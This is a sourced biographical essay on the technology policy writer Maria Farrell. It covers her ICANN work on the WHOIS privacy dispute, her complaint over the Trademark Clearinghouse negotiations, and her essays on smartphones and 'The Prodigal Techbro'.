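# Maria Farrell: from internet governance to writing on technology and power

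## Her career in outline

Maria Farrell is an Irish writer and speaker in London who focuses on the power of technology companies. She worked in technology policy for about twenty years, for business associations, the World Bank and ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's domain names. Most readers know her through "We Need To Rewild The Internet", a 2024 essay she wrote with the technologist Robin Berjon. According to *Maria Farrell*, an author's note on RIPE Labs, a site run by Europe's internet address registry, the essay has come out in three translations, the French magazine *Philosophie* chose it for a special issue of key ideas for 2025, and it was due to appear in that year's *Best American Science and Nature Writing*. She is writing a book on the same theme and has long contributed to the group blog Crooked Timber.

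Most published accounts of her career are short biographical notes that she supplied to conference organisers, publishers and other hosts. ICANN's announcements and the British company register, Companies House, independently cover parts of her career and confirm the order of her jobs and most of the dates. The discrepancies are small. One concerns a job title and another concerns when a teaching post ended.

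### Business associations, 2000 to 2004

Farrell studied history and politics at University College Dublin from 1990 to 1994 and worked for four years in film and television production in Ireland and Britain. She then took master's degrees in interactive media at the Dublin Institute of Technology (1999) and in government at the London School of Economics (2000). When ICANN announced her appointment, it described this background and the three jobs that followed it (ICANN, 2005).

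Farrell then held two policy jobs in London. She worked on electronic law for the Law Society, the professional body for solicitors in England and Wales, and advised the Confederation of British Industry, an employers' lobby group, on e-business policy. CircleID's *Maria Farrell*, a contributor's page on a news site about internet infrastructure, gives only the combined dates 2000–2002, so the length of each job is unclear. From 2002 to 2004 she worked in Paris for the International Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies to governments and international bodies, and managed its policy on e-business, computing and telecoms.

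In *Public Statement accepting nomination*, written when she stood for a seat on an ICANN council, Farrell (2012) said that she had worked mostly on data protection and information security at the Law Society and the Chamber, with some telecoms. These employers represented solicitors and companies, so she probably first dealt with privacy law as it affected those who had to comply with it. Her later work in digital rights, the movement that defends privacy and free expression online, took the perspective of the people whose data that law protects.

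### ICANN, 2005 to 2010

Computers find each other on the internet by numeric addresses, which people cannot easily remember. The domain name system translates a website's name into its numeric address, which the browser uses to connect. A name has to lead to the same place whoever looks it up, which requires one agreed list of endings, such as .com and .org, and of the company, called a registry, that runs each one. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates that list and the supply of numeric addresses. Other companies, called registrars, sell individual names to the public. Registries and registrars must follow ICANN's policies under their contracts.

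ICANN's rules affect privacy and speech, although it does not host websites or decide what they may publish. Anyone who registers a domain name has to provide contact details. For many years WHOIS, a public lookup service, showed who had registered a name and how to reach them, so a person who set up a site criticising an employer or a government could expose their home address. The rules affect speech because they determine which domain endings may exist and when a trademark owner can take a name from the person who registered it, and a site that loses its name loses most of the ways readers can find it. David Cake, then chair of the campaign group Electronic Frontiers Australia, wrote in a candidate statement circulated on the same mailing list as Farrell's that the council they both hoped to join was one of the most useful places to work for free expression and privacy.

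That council belongs to the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that develops policy for endings such as .com and .org. Country endings such as .uk have a separate organisation. Registries, registrars, business users and noncommercial users all have places in the GNSO, and civil society organisations take part through its Noncommercial Stakeholder Group. ICANN's staff typically begin the policy process by setting out a problem in a report. Volunteers from the groups then work towards a proposal that most of them can accept, the GNSO Council votes on it, and ICANN's board decides whether to adopt it. Governments have no seats in these groups but advise the board through their own committee.

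Farrell joined ICANN in February 2005, according to her archived staff page, and ICANN announced her as GNSO Policy Officer on 2 March. She later described herself as the first person to hold such a post full time for the GNSO. The announcement gives only her title, but it mentions that a colleague, Barbara Roseman, had until then supported the council and its task forces as a consultant, which fits Farrell's account. In *Changes in GNSO staff support*, Denise Michel (2007), ICANN's vice president for policy development, circulated the advertisement for Farrell's successor. According to the advertisement, the policy officer wrote issue reports and meeting summaries, organised meetings, gathered public comments, tracked the GNSO's projects and helped its members towards consensus. The officer could influence how questions reached the council but could not vote on them. Farrell did this job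 for about two years and spent a good part of that time on WHOIS. While in the post, she also earned a part-time MBA at the Vlerick Leuven Gent Management School in Belgium.

On 31 July 2007 Michel announced that Farrell was moving to "an important, new position in ICANN's Communications Department". Accounts of her new title differ. ICANN's staff page lists her as Director, Information Coordination Unit, within Corporate Affairs. Farrell's own 2012 statement refers more modestly to an internal communications role in a new Corporate Affairs team. Later notes, including Privacy Conference 2018's *Maria Farrell*, describe her as "deputy head of corporate affairs". All three descriptions may well fit the same job, since the director of a unit can also be the deputy head of a department, but ICANN's page does not call her deputy head. ICANNWiki, a reference site about the organisation, credits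 her with managing corporate affairs, communications between the board and other departments, and the staff who worked on translation and on two committees. It relies for this partly on her LinkedIn profile, so it adds detail to her account without independently confirming it.

She left ICANN in 2010, and later returned to its policymaking as a volunteer, on the GNSO Council, for noncommercial users.

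### infoDev and Brazil's electronic waste

She next worked for infoDev, a World Bank programme on technology and development that began in September 1995 to help poorer countries benefit from telecommunications. In 2011 DFID, then the British government's development department, described it as helping donors and developing countries use technology for economic growth and poverty reduction. By then infoDev was focusing less on connecting countries to the internet and more on local firms that could build services on the new networks. The World Bank's *Growing Innovation* (2012) counted about 400 business incubators in the infoDev network, in more than 100 countries, which offered new companies mentoring, work space and sometimes seed money. infoDev also published handbooks for telecoms regulators.

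Farrell worked there full time as a communications consultant. Her 2012 statement does not date the job, but she must have held it between leaving ICANN in 2010 and August 2012, when she described it as past. By then she was self-employed and had one current contract, also with infoDev, under which she was finishing "a policy advisory project for the government of Brazil on electronic waste" (discarded computers, phones and other devices). ICANNWiki gives her title as Task Manager for the project. According to a speaker's note, the RSA's *Maria Farrell*, she led the project, which dealt with the economic feasibility of national policies on such waste.

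The resulting study was almost certainly *Wasting no Opportunity – The Case for Managing Brazil's Electronic Waste*, since its client, subject and date all match. Brazil's Ministry of Science and Technology requested and funded it, and the World Bank summarised its findings in *Sustainable e-waste management, key for future protection of Brazil’s environment* (2013). Brazilians bought almost 770,000 tablets in the third quarter of 2012, more than twice as many as a year earlier, and the World Bank expected annual electronic waste to grow from 6.5 to 8 kilograms per person by 2015. Old devices release mercury and lead, which contaminate soil and water and can harm people who pick through rubbish for a living.

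The study recommended that Brazil concentrate on collecting the waste and on the first stages of processing (sorting, crushing and taking devices apart), because these brought the most jobs and the greatest environmental benefit for the money invested. Brazil already had a national waste law, but the government still had to agree with the electronics industry on how to carry it out. An industry representative told the World Bank that this was hard because the products differed too much for a single collection standard, and the few recycling companies were so unevenly spread that transport was expensive. Government and industry had set themselves a deadline of 2014.

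In that summary the World Bank named Vanda Scartezini as one of the study's authors and did not mention Farrell. The claim that Farrell led the project therefore relies on her own notes, and how much of the analysis she did is unknown.

Farrell had one other consulting contract in this period. She wrote the business case and tender documents, and prepared the financial modelling, for the London government's planned bid for its own domain ending, .london. The contract ended in December 2011. She disclosed it in her candidate statement for the GNSO council because the GNSO makes the policy for new domain endings of this kind.

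### The Open Rights Group

While still consulting for infoDev, Farrell joined the board of the Open Rights Group, a British organisation that campaigns for privacy and free speech online. The group was founded in 2005 and has more than 40,000 members and supporters, with local groups in cities from Brighton to Glasgow, according to its *Who We Are*. It lobbies, runs public campaigns and goes to court. It opposes, among other things, state surveillance, companies that profit from personal data, online censorship and restrictive copyright law. In one case it raised more than £33,000 to challenge an exemption in data protection law that let officials withhold people's own records from them in immigration matters.

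Companies House records Farrell as a director of Open Rights Group from 15 September 2011 to 6 August 2018, and the group's *Annual Report 2018* gives the same date for her retirement. Three other directors stepped down that day and three new ones took office, so her departure looks like part of a general renewal of the board.

The directors are unpaid. They oversee the organisation, vote on its decisions and have a company director's legal duty to act in its interests. Members of the group and its advisory council help choose the board, which had nine seats when the group published its *ORG BOARD ELECTION RESULTS 2021*. Farrell's longest documented period of digital rights work thus included responsibility for a campaigning organisation during a large fight over surveillance. Campaigning around the Investigatory Powers Act, an extensive new surveillance law, dominated 2016, according to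 Open Rights Group's *Annual Report 2016*. The company filings and annual reports list her name and dates but do not record what she argued for on the board or which campaigns she worked on.

She has since sat on the advisory council, a lighter commitment. Open Rights Group's *Make a difference!* (2022), a call for new members, described the council as volunteers who attend three meetings a year and answer occasional questions from staff. They have no vote on the group's decisions and no fiduciary responsibility, the legal duty that directors bear. Under the rules in Open Rights Group's *Nominations for ORG’s Advisory Council are open* (2017), however, past and present council members helped to elect a third of the board. Her place on the council is evidence that the group values her advice, but it does not make her responsible for the group's positions. In 2012 she had also listed a seat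 on its "Policy Advisory Board", perhaps an earlier name for the same council.

### Consulting, teaching and a doctorate

From 2014 to 2016 Farrell was a senior consultant at InterConnect Communications, which advised on internet infrastructure and policy. She also designed and taught its courses on internet governance, cyber security and privacy. Her declaration of interests at ICANN confirms the start date. In it Farrell (2014) named InterConnect as her employer, noted that the company had done paid work for ICANN, and promised to take no part in such work or discussions of it while she sat on the GNSO Council.

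In the same years she taught part of Oxford University's doctoral programme in cyber security. Greene & Heaton's *Maria Farrell*, a page by her literary agency, lists her as an instructor in cybersecurity policy at the university's Centre for Doctoral Training in Cyber Security from 2014 to 2018. Open Rights Group's *Maria Farrell* describes her teaching there in the present tense. That entry also calls her a former director, so it was written or revised after August 2018. It was most likely accurate around then and has not been updated, so the agency's end date is the better guide.

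Greene & Heaton also describe her as completing a PhD in creative writing at Goldsmiths, University of London. Their page is undated, so it is unclear whether she has finished. The more recent RIPE Labs note names the Dublin and London universities where she took her earlier degrees but not Goldsmiths, which may mean she was still working on the doctorate. The note also omits her MBA, though, so the omission of Goldsmiths is weak evidence.

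## Two roles at ICANN: staff author and noncommercial representative

Farrell took part in ICANN's policymaking first as a member of staff and later as a representative of noncommercial users. From 2005 to 2007, she wrote up a long dispute about WHOIS. Her staff job required her to stay neutral in it, so only the later role is good evidence of her own views. She joined the GNSO Council in October 2012, and by the end of November she had formally accused ICANN's staff of favouring commercial interests.

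### The dispute over WHOIS

In the mid-2000s, a WHOIS lookup gave the name and postal address of a domain name's holder, along with details for an administrative contact, who could answer questions about the registration, and a technical contact, who looked after the servers. A company might name three different people, but someone with a personal website often had only themselves to name, unless they paid for a proxy service, which replaced the customer's details with its own.

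In February 2005, the month Farrell arrived, the GNSO merged three task forces on WHOIS into one. Registries, registrars, noncommercial users, business users, internet service providers and intellectual property owners sent members. The GNSO's *Final Task Force Report on WHOIS Services* (2007) records their arguments and summarizes 43 public comments.

Registrars wanted to publish less WHOIS data. Ross Rader, one of their representatives, wrote in November 2005 that the published data made identity theft, phishing and renewal scams easier. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, went further, arguing that WHOIS conflicted with national privacy laws and that anonymous registration "may be critical for political, artistic and religious expression". It said anyone who wanted the data for a non-technical reason should have to go through due process.

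Trademark owners used WHOIS to find and write to people they suspected of selling fakes or misusing a brand. Disney, eBay and the Motion Picture Association wanted to keep this direct access. Two charities, the American Red Cross and the March of Dimes, did too, so support extended beyond business. The Coalition Against Unsolicited Commercial E-mail, an anti-spam group, feared that criminals would hide behind any new privacy rule. It thought such a rule would give a little privacy to the relatively few people who register domain names but would leave all other internet users worse off.

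Enforcement agencies had mixed views. The internet bureau of New York's attorney general accepted that individuals with non-commercial sites had a privacy interest, but wanted the identities of commercial site holders to remain public. OPTA, the Dutch telecoms regulator, would accept removing registrants' names from the public lookup if investigators could still get them.

The groups also disagreed about what WHOIS was for. In April 2006 the GNSO Council adopted a narrow working definition, which said that WHOIS existed to help people reach someone who could fix problems with a domain name's technical settings. Several trademark owners asked whether fraud or infringement would count as an "operational issue".

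### Two proposals for hiding contact details

The registrars' proposal, which the task force revised during 2006, was called the Operational Point of Contact (OPoC). The registrant, meaning the person who registers a name, would nominate at least one such contact. WHOIS would show the contact's name, address, phone number and email address in place of the administrative and technical contacts. It would continue to show the registrant's name, country and state or province, but not their postal address. The contact would either solve technical problems with the name or pass messages to someone who could. Registrars would still collect and keep the registrant's full details.

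The proposal also covered false entries. When someone reported an error, the registrar would have to alert the contact or the registrant. If neither updated the entry in time, the registrar would have to suspend or cancel the name. Disney and eBay both criticised the idea of an intermediary but thought the rules on false entries were a step forward.

In September 2006 the intellectual property owners introduced a rival proposal, "Special Circumstances", based on the rules for the Dutch domain .nl. Full publication would remain the norm. An individual with a non-commercial site could apply for an exemption when registering the name, and an outside company under contract to ICANN would decide within about five days. The applicant had to show that publication endangered their personal safety or security and that only hiding the data would protect them. Exemptions would last for a fixed period,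 perhaps a year, and the company would periodically check that the site was still non-commercial. Shelters for abused women and similar services could also apply.

A woman in Dublin might run a website about local politics from her home without paying for a proxy. The table shows what a stranger would find by looking up her domain name.

| | Existing rules | OPoC | Special Circumstances, if she qualified |
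|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Hers | Hers, plus the intermediary's | The registrar's |
| Postal address | Her home | The intermediary's, plus her country and region | The registrar's |
| Phone and email | Hers | The intermediary's | The registrar's |

Under the OPoC proposal, she would get this protection without giving a reason if she named someone else as her contact. Under Special Circumstances, she would have to make a case, and her site would stay offline while she waited. A general dislike of having her address online would probably not be enough, because the proposal borrowed its test from the Dutch registry, which did not accept an unspecified fear of spam or invasion of privacy. If her request failed, the lookup would show everything it showed before. She would also lose the option of using a proxy, because the proposal phased out the proxy services that registrars ran.

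Special Circumstances could therefore hide more than the OPoC proposal, including the registrant's name, but for far fewer people. Karl Auerbach objected in a public comment that privacy should be the default, not the exception. Steve Metalitz, answering comments for the intellectual property owners, replied only that the proposal was based on the opposite view.

Critics of the OPoC proposal concentrated on the intermediary contact. Nobody had defined how quickly the contact must act or whether it had to forward a lawyer's letter. The registrars would not make forwarding compulsory. They thought registrants should make sure they received important notices, as people do with letters about tax. The National Arbitration Forum, which handled disputes over domain names, pointed out that a registrant had only 20 days to answer a complaint, so a slow contact could use up much of that time. Rader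 answered that registrants had good reason to choose a reliable contact, because they risked losing the name if they missed such notices. That incentive is weak for a fraudster who plans to abandon the name within weeks. Rader also admitted that nobody could tell whether registrants would become harder to reach until someone tried the system.

### The vote and what happened to WHOIS

The task force voted by email in March 2007, and the OPoC proposal won by 7 votes to 6. The members for registries, registrars and noncommercial users voted for it, two from each group, as did Avri Doria, an independent member. The six members for business users, internet service providers and intellectual property owners voted against. Those three groups had abstained in an earlier straw poll but moved to opposition over the winter. In the public comments, fourteen submissions backed Special Circumstances, with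 or without reservations, and six backed the OPoC proposal, with one organisation counted on both sides. Most of the fourteen came from companies and trade associations, so they are a poor guide to what ordinary registrants wanted.

Neither side had worked out who should be able to see the data that WHOIS would no longer publish. The OPoC proposal would have had police and trademark owners ask each registrar case by case, with a statement of best practice as a guide. The registries voted for the proposal but thought access still needed considerable work. Special Circumstances promised a procedure for such requests but left the details for later.

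Farrell wrote up the task force's work, and the page headers of its first report name her as the author. *Preliminary Task Force Report on Whois Services* (Farrell, 2006) listed what the members had and had not agreed, described both proposals and recorded which groups supported each. All nine members who voted on publishing it voted yes, including members on opposing sides such as Metalitz and Milton Mueller, a noncommercial member, which suggests that both sides found her account fair. The final report names no individual author, but it repeats much of her earlier text, so she probably prepared that as well. She sent it to the Council on 12 March. Her covering email, *Final Task Force Report on Whois Services* (Farrell, 2007), gave the result and named the two recommendations without commenting on either. A notice on ICANN's website, also titled *Final Task Force Report on Whois Services*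 (ICANN, 2007), added that staff had prepared notes on the practical problems each proposal raised.

These documents cannot show which proposal Farrell preferred. The arguments in them come from the task force and the public, and Rader and Metalitz themselves wrote the replies to the comments.

The GNSO Council rejected the OPoC proposal in October 2007, after Farrell had moved to her communications job, and asked for studies of WHOIS instead. Registrants' details stayed public for another decade. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, restricts the publication of personal data and carries large fines. Days before it took effect, ICANN's board adopted emergency rules that let registrars and registries withhold most personal details. A permanent policy replaced those rules in August 2025. By then, a newer lookup system, the Registration Data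 Access Protocol, had taken over from WHOIS for endings such as .com.

A lookup of the Dublin woman's site today would typically show her country and region, and a web form or anonymous email address to contact her. It would not show her name, which the OPoC proposal would have published. Anyone who wants the hidden details still has to ask, and the registrar usually decides whether to release them, so the question the task force left open in 2007 is still disputed.

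### A seat for noncommercial users

Farrell joined the Noncommercial Users Constituency, one of the groups within the Noncommercial Stakeholder Group (NCSG), in 2010, around the time she left ICANN's staff. She then represented the constituency on ICANN's Nominating Committee, which chooses some of the organisation's board members and some members of the GNSO Council. ICANNWiki lists her on the 2011 and 2012 committees. She resigned from the committee in June 2012 and accepted a nomination for the GNSO Council that August.

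Doria nominated Farrell in *Nomination of Maria Farrell for GNSO council slot from NCSG* (Doria, 2012), praising her service on the committee and describing her as a well-respected former member of staff. Robin Gross, a lawyer who ran the civil liberties group IP Justice, seconded the nomination in a reply under the same title, calling Farrell dedicated and respected (Gross, 2012). Both women had voted for the OPoC proposal in 2007. Their support shows that two people on the privacy side of that dispute trusted Farrell five years later, but it does not show that she had agreed with them at the time.

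In her candidate statement, Farrell promised to advocate "for freedom of expression and privacy as they relate to GNSO issues" and to make sure policy reflected noncommercial users' interests. She also wanted to involve more of the group's members in the GNSO's working groups. The statement is better evidence of her priorities than of what she achieved.

She held the seat from October 2012 to November 2014, according to the GNSO's membership page *Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group*. An NCSG committee list names her as chair of the group's policy committee for the second of those years.

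### The Trademark Clearinghouse complaint

When Farrell joined the Council, ICANN was preparing to add more than a thousand new domain endings. Trademark owners feared having to defend their brands in each one. ICANN responded with the Trademark Clearinghouse, a central database where an owner could have a trademark checked and recorded once for all the new endings. ICANN set it up in March 2013, according to CircleID's *ICANN Report Shows Few Trademark Holders Using gTLD Sunrise Period* (2016).

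The database supported two services. In the "sunrise" period before an ending opened to the public, trademark owners could register names that matched their marks. In the "claims" period that followed, anyone trying to register a matching name would have to acknowledge a warning first, and the trademark owner would be notified if they went ahead. ICANN's rulebook for the new endings, the Applicant Guidebook, set the claims period at 60 days and covered only exact matches.

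In October 2012 the GNSO's business and intellectual property groups asked ICANN for eight changes. Fadi Chehadé, ICANN's new chief executive, called invitation-only meetings in Brussels and Los Angeles to discuss them. *ICANN's 11th-Hour Domain Name Trademark Policy Negotiations* (Gross, 2012) describes the Los Angeles meeting, which Gross attended on 15 November. The participants rejected the most drastic request, which would have let trademark owners block names across all the new endings. ICANN's staff then produced a "strawman", a draft for discussion, with several smaller concessions. It extended the claims period to 90 days and offered a further 6 to 12 months of warnings for a fee. It also let an owner add up to 50 variations of a trademark if someone had previously registered those variations abusively.

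Gross had little objection to the longer claims period. She was more worried about the variations. If a company had once won a dispute over a misspelling of its name, a critic or a fan club that later wanted the same misspelling for a lawful site would now get a warning. A court might treat anyone who ignored the warning as a knowing infringer, who can face heavier penalties than an accidental one. Gross expected this to discourage people from setting up sites that criticised companies.

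Farrell objected mainly to how ICANN had reached the draft. She asked ICANN on 19 November to publish the participants' names and received no reply. She wrote to Chehadé a week later, and on 29 November told her fellow councillors that the GNSO should not have to "rubber-stamp the outcomes of a flawed process". The next day she complained to the Ombudsman, the official who investigates claims that ICANN has treated someone unfairly.

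In her complaint, *ICANN Ombudsman Case System* (2012), which she shared with her NCSG colleagues, Farrell accused staff of disregarding an agreement the GNSO's groups had already reached and of negotiating in secret with commercial interests. The noncommercial group had received four invitations but could not fill them because of the short notice and lack of help with travel. Its members, unlike many commercial participants, were not paid by an employer to attend. She counted two noncommercial and twelve commercial participants in Los Angeles. Staff took straw polls despite this imbalance, and the meeting ran late and reached "agreements" after some noncommercial participants had left to catch flights.

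Farrell had not been at the meetings, so she relied for much of this on people who had. Gross's account supports the main points. Gross put the imbalance at twelve to one, but she was counting those present for the discussion of the strawman, when she had already left and only one colleague remained, by phone. Kevin Murphy of the industry news site Domain Incite reported in December 2012 that ICANN had not broadcast the talks and that participants said staff had asked them not to tweet or blog about them.

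In effect, the complaint was that ICANN's staff had lacked the neutrality and transparency that Farrell's own first job there had required. It also raised the problem of who has the means to take part in making the internet's rules. Farrell later criticised technical standards bodies in her essay with Berjon.

ICANN's public account was quite different. Chehadé (2012) wrote after Brussels that commercial and noncommercial users, registrars and registries had all contributed to a constructive discussion. In a second post, *Trademark Clearinghouse Update*, Chehadé (2012) called the Los Angeles talks "implementation discussions". That word mattered because new policy has to go through the GNSO, while staff can settle the details of how to carry out existing policy. Gross recalled staff saying in Los Angeles that all the requests were policy changes. Domain Incite, however, quoted a comment from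 the trademark side arguing that adjusting these protections should not require the full policy process, because a team working on implementation had designed them in the first place.

The Ombudsman, Chris LaHatte, a New Zealand lawyer and mediator, could recommend changes but not order them. LaHatte (2012) announced in *Trademark Clearinghouse* on 12 December that he had received a complaint, had formed no view and wanted to hear from people on both sides. Farrell (2012) told colleagues in *Update on ombudsman complaint on TMCH "closed" meetings* that she had agreed to the announcement because she thought the matter was of public interest. She invited them to respond "one way or the other". It is unclear what LaHatte concluded.

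In January 2013, Chehadé admitted to registries and registrars in Amsterdam that he had made "one big mistake" by not understanding that the trademark groups were seeking a second chance to get what they wanted. Murphy's article on the remarks, which DelBianco (2013) passed on to ICANN's business users in *ICANN CEO remarks on Strawman*, credited Farrell's complaint with helping to change Chehadé's mind. This was Murphy's interpretation. In the remarks he quoted, Chehadé did not mention Farrell or accept that staff had been biased.

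Despite the admission, ICANN included the 50 variations in the strawman decisions it announced on 20 March 2013. CircleID's *ICANN Board Asked to Review Decision to Expand Trademark Rights* (2013) reported that in April the NCSG asked the board to return to exact matches, the rule in force when companies applied to run the new endings. According to a timeline in the NCSG's *Is ICANN Accountable, Transparent, and "Bottom-Up" in its Governance?*, ICANN refused in May and revised its reasoning after protests, and a board committee approved the refusal on 2 July. ICANN held that the variations carried out an existing policy and did not create a new one. The Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body that had lobbied for stronger protection, welcomed the decision in *ICANN Rejects Reconsideration Request Regarding "Strawman"*.

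Farrell's side got an admission from the chief executive but lost on the rule it cared about most. The NCSG as a whole made the request to the board, and how much of it she wrote is unknown.

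## Crooked Timber and "The Prodigal Techbro"

Farrell wrote publicly about internet policy before she joined ICANN and continued, with some long gaps, through both of her roles there. She published most of this writing on Crooked Timber, a group blog about politics, philosophy, economics and culture whose contributors are mostly academics. She could give opinions on the blog that she would have had to leave out of a staff report.

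### Posts from 2003 to 2011

Chris Bertram, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, had the idea for Crooked Timber in early 2003, when he no longer had time to run a blog alone. It started that July with eight writers. In *Truckin'*, Bertram (2013) recalled that Farrell was the only woman. Her brother Henry Farrell, a political scientist, had brought her in from Gallowglass, an earlier blog where she sometimes wrote with him. Crooked Timber takes no advertising money and relies on volunteers. By its twentieth birthday it had 12,513 posts, according to *Happy 20th birthday Crooked Timber!* (Bertram, 2023). When Bertram asked readers for their favourites, "everything by Maria" was a popular answer. He listed five of her posts, most with titles that suggest personal essays, so many readers probably did not think of her mainly as a technology writer.

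Farrell's technology posts began in the blog's first months, while she was working for the International Chamber of Commerce. In September 2003 she welcomed the European Parliament's changes to a software patent law that she thought would otherwise protect large firms from competition. In late October she told readers that WHOIS would be the most important item at ICANN's next meeting for anyone who cared about privacy and free expression. She wrote that WHOIS data existed so that network administrators could fix technical problems, but that trademark and copyright owners, police, oppressive regimes, stalkers and spammers wanted it for other purposes. She took this public position in favor of privacy about sixteen months before ICANN hired her.

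Farrell became much more guarded after joining ICANN's staff. In *ICANN policy blegging*, a July 2006 post, she explained that she never blogged about work because her employer "gets sued every 5 minutes" and had endless stakeholders, dozens of them bloggers. She made an exception to ask readers to apply for unpaid positions on ICANN's board and councils. When one reader asked if she could reassure people who found ICANN's governance dysfunctional, she told him to do his homework and make up his own mind.

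She wrote more freely about other organisations. In September 2007 Google called for new international privacy rules, modelled on a framework from APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. Google's privacy lawyer, Peter Fleischer, reportedly argued that the existing 1980 guidelines and 1995 European directive predated the modern internet. Farrell rejected this argument and called the APEC principles a weak model for anyone who cared about privacy. The following April she complained of dry spells in her blogging, which she blamed partly on a job that kept her from writing about her own subject.

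Her tone changed after she left ICANN's staff. At a meeting in San Francisco in March 2011, she criticised how the chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, was running ICANN, in front of the board and several hundred other people. She published the speech on Crooked Timber as *The hollowing out of ICANN must stop*, and wrote of widespread horror at "near-vandalism". By August the board had decided not to renew Beckstrom's contract. Farrell had wanted to make the problem impossible to ignore, but it is unknown whether she influenced the decision. Beckstrom's successor was Chehadé, whose staff she accused of secrecy in 2012.

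### "This is your phone on feminism"

In 2019 Farrell began to reach readers outside the blog with essays for The Conversationalist, an online magazine. She wrote the first, *This is your phone on feminism* (September 2019), after giving a talk on smartphones and cybersecurity in Austria. Nearly everyone in the audience said they liked or loved their phone. When she asked who trusted theirs, one young man raised his hand and then faltered. She told them that love without trust is "the definition of an abusive relationship".

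Farrell compares phone and app companies to abusive partners because they monitor their users, leak their secrets, make it hard to leave and then tell them to show more willpower. Her main point is that individual self-restraint cannot fix this, because the business depends on collecting data and holding attention. She calls the time and data that users hand over "attentional labour", drawing on the philosopher Kate Manne's work on the care and attention that women are expected to give men. She wants phones that are loyal to their owners, and proposes treating the services on them like utilities, with capped revenues and a duty to serve everyone, alongside stricter privacy and competition rules.

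Farrell admits that comparing a phone company to an abuser comes close to trivialising violence, but her proposals, such as a cap on revenues, do not depend on the comparison. Her most practical use of feminism is to find security flaws. Campaigners against domestic violence had warned for years that stalkers used Strava, an app that records people's runs, to follow women. The American military later realised that an enemy could use it to track soldiers. Designers who had asked how a violent ex-partner might use the app could have found the problem much earlier.

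Boing Boing's *This is your smartphone on feminism* (2019) summarised the essay. In a Crooked Timber post with the essay's title, Farrell said she was proud of the essay and tried to take the parallel with Manne further, but was not sure it worked.

### "The Prodigal Techbro"

Her next widely read essay was *The Prodigal Techbro*, which The Conversationalist published on 5 March 2020. It opens with a senior executive who was leaving a marketing firm, wanted to "give back" and asked Farrell to introduce him to digital rights activists. They had coffee, she liked him, and she made the introductions. Afterwards she wondered why she had been so ready to help.

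In the New Testament parable, a son takes his inheritance early and wastes it while his brother stays home and works. The prodigal ends up starving in a pigsty. He realises that his father's servants live better than he does, and sets out for home to ask for a place as one of them. His father throws him a feast instead, and the brother complains that he was never given even a goat.

Farrell's modern prodigal is a technology executive who suddenly sees that his former employer does harm and becomes an expert on restraining it. Newspapers, think tanks and publishers welcome him. She names four such men:

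- Roger McNamee, an early investor in Facebook who testified to Congress about Russian disinformation on the site.
- Tristan Harris, formerly a "design ethicist" at Google, who ran the Center for Humane Technology, a group that campaigns against addictive design.
- James Williams, another former Google employee who wrote about attention. Farrell had spoken at the launch of his book.
- Ross Lajeunesse, who had been Google's head of international relations and was seeking a Democratic nomination for the US Senate.

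She wishes them well and is glad of some of their work, including McNamee's testimony. But she argues that their stories leave out the pigsty, the stage in which the man admits that he was wrong, recognises whom he hurt and accepts a loss of status. They go straight from an innocent past to a position of moral authority. Her main example is Lajeunesse, who wrote that he left Google because it had changed. Farrell replies that he joined in 2008, when the company was already avoiding tax and collecting personal data on a huge scale, and stayed for more than a decade. In her view, Google had only begun to treat some insiders as it had always treated outsiders.

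Her second complaint concerns moral hazard, the economic term for people taking more risks because someone else will bear the cost. Suppose two graduates start work in 2008, one at Google and the other at a small privacy group. Twelve years later, the public turns against big technology companies. The first graduate gets a book deal because he has savings, contacts and a dramatic change of heart to describe, while the second, who has been making the same criticisms all along, still struggles to pay the rent. Others might conclude that it is best to take the well-paid job first and express regret later.

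In half an hour, Farrell found six people in her own contacts who had needed no conversion. Nighat Dad defends women and dissidents online in Pakistan, and Gus Hosein runs Privacy International in London. Bianca Wylie helped slow a plan by Google's parent company to develop part of Toronto. Aral Balkan criticises rights groups that take sponsorship from the companies they campaign against. hvale vale works on women's and sexual rights online in the Balkans. Robin Gross, who had seconded Farrell's nomination to the GNSO Council, has spent decades opposing excessive copyright.

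Farrell's third complaint is about remedies. A man who believes that good people built a good company and then made mistakes will want to put the engineers back in charge or adjust a few incentives. She thinks such men reassure the public when the industry needs structural change. If they lead the discussion, more radical proposals get less attention and nobody fully examines how things went wrong.

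She advises former executives to read the existing research in their own time, join organisations that already do the work and "sit quietly at the back and listen". She says they should pass invitations on to activists, especially women and people of colour. In her view, they are making amends for having taken too much, and are wrong to see this as the next stage of a career or as giving something back. She also criticises herself for giving well-connected men the time and introductions that she owed to activists who would never have asked, and calls herself a "prodigal daughter" with regrets.

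### Does the argument hold?

The claim about incentives is the weakest of the three. Few graduates are likely to take a job at Google because they hope to become famous critics of it a decade later, and the salary is reason enough to take it. Farrell also gives examples but doesn't compare how much money or press coverage each group received. Her complaint about fairness is stronger. Conferences have limited speaking slots and foundations have limited budgets, so choosing a former executive can mean turning down someone who understood the problem earlier.

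Former insiders also know things that outsiders can only suspect. The clearest example came in 2021, after the essay, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, released thousands of internal documents, including the company's research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Farrell's argument still holds if it is about insiders' authority rather than their testimony. Someone who saw what a company did is a valuable witness, but may know little about regulation or what campaigners have already tried.

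Farrell accepts that everyone needs second chances and that people should have a reason to do better. But the rewards that make it easier to leave a harmful company and speak out also make it easier to join one without worrying. If critics greeted every defector coldly, there would probably be fewer defectors. Her advice partly solves this problem by letting people change sides but asking them to give up the publicity, for example by handing a speaking invitation to someone else, which is much harder to fake than an apology.

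Her claim about remedies fits those who mainly want less distracting apps, but it fits McNamee poorly because he had already called for antitrust action against the largest platforms.

### Replies and a follow-up

Published responses were mostly admiring. In *The fable of the prodigal TechBro*, *Observer* columnist John Naughton praised the essay's "satirical disdain" and agreed that much of the media had fallen for these conversions. In a short note on his website, *The Prodigal Techbro*, Nielsen remarked that the parable is at least as much about the son who never left.

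The essay spread again in September 2020, when Netflix released *The Social Dilemma*, a documentary about the harms of social media that prominently featured one of the men Farrell had named. The software developer Ben Werdmuller made a similar criticism of the film in *The tech bro whitewash*, without mentioning Farrell. He had been building decentralised social networks in 2004 and wrote that people like him could see the dangers of Facebook's model even then, which supports Farrell's view that the harms were foreseeable. But Werdmuller was kinder about motives. He had a friend at the Center for Humane Technology and believed its staff were sincere.

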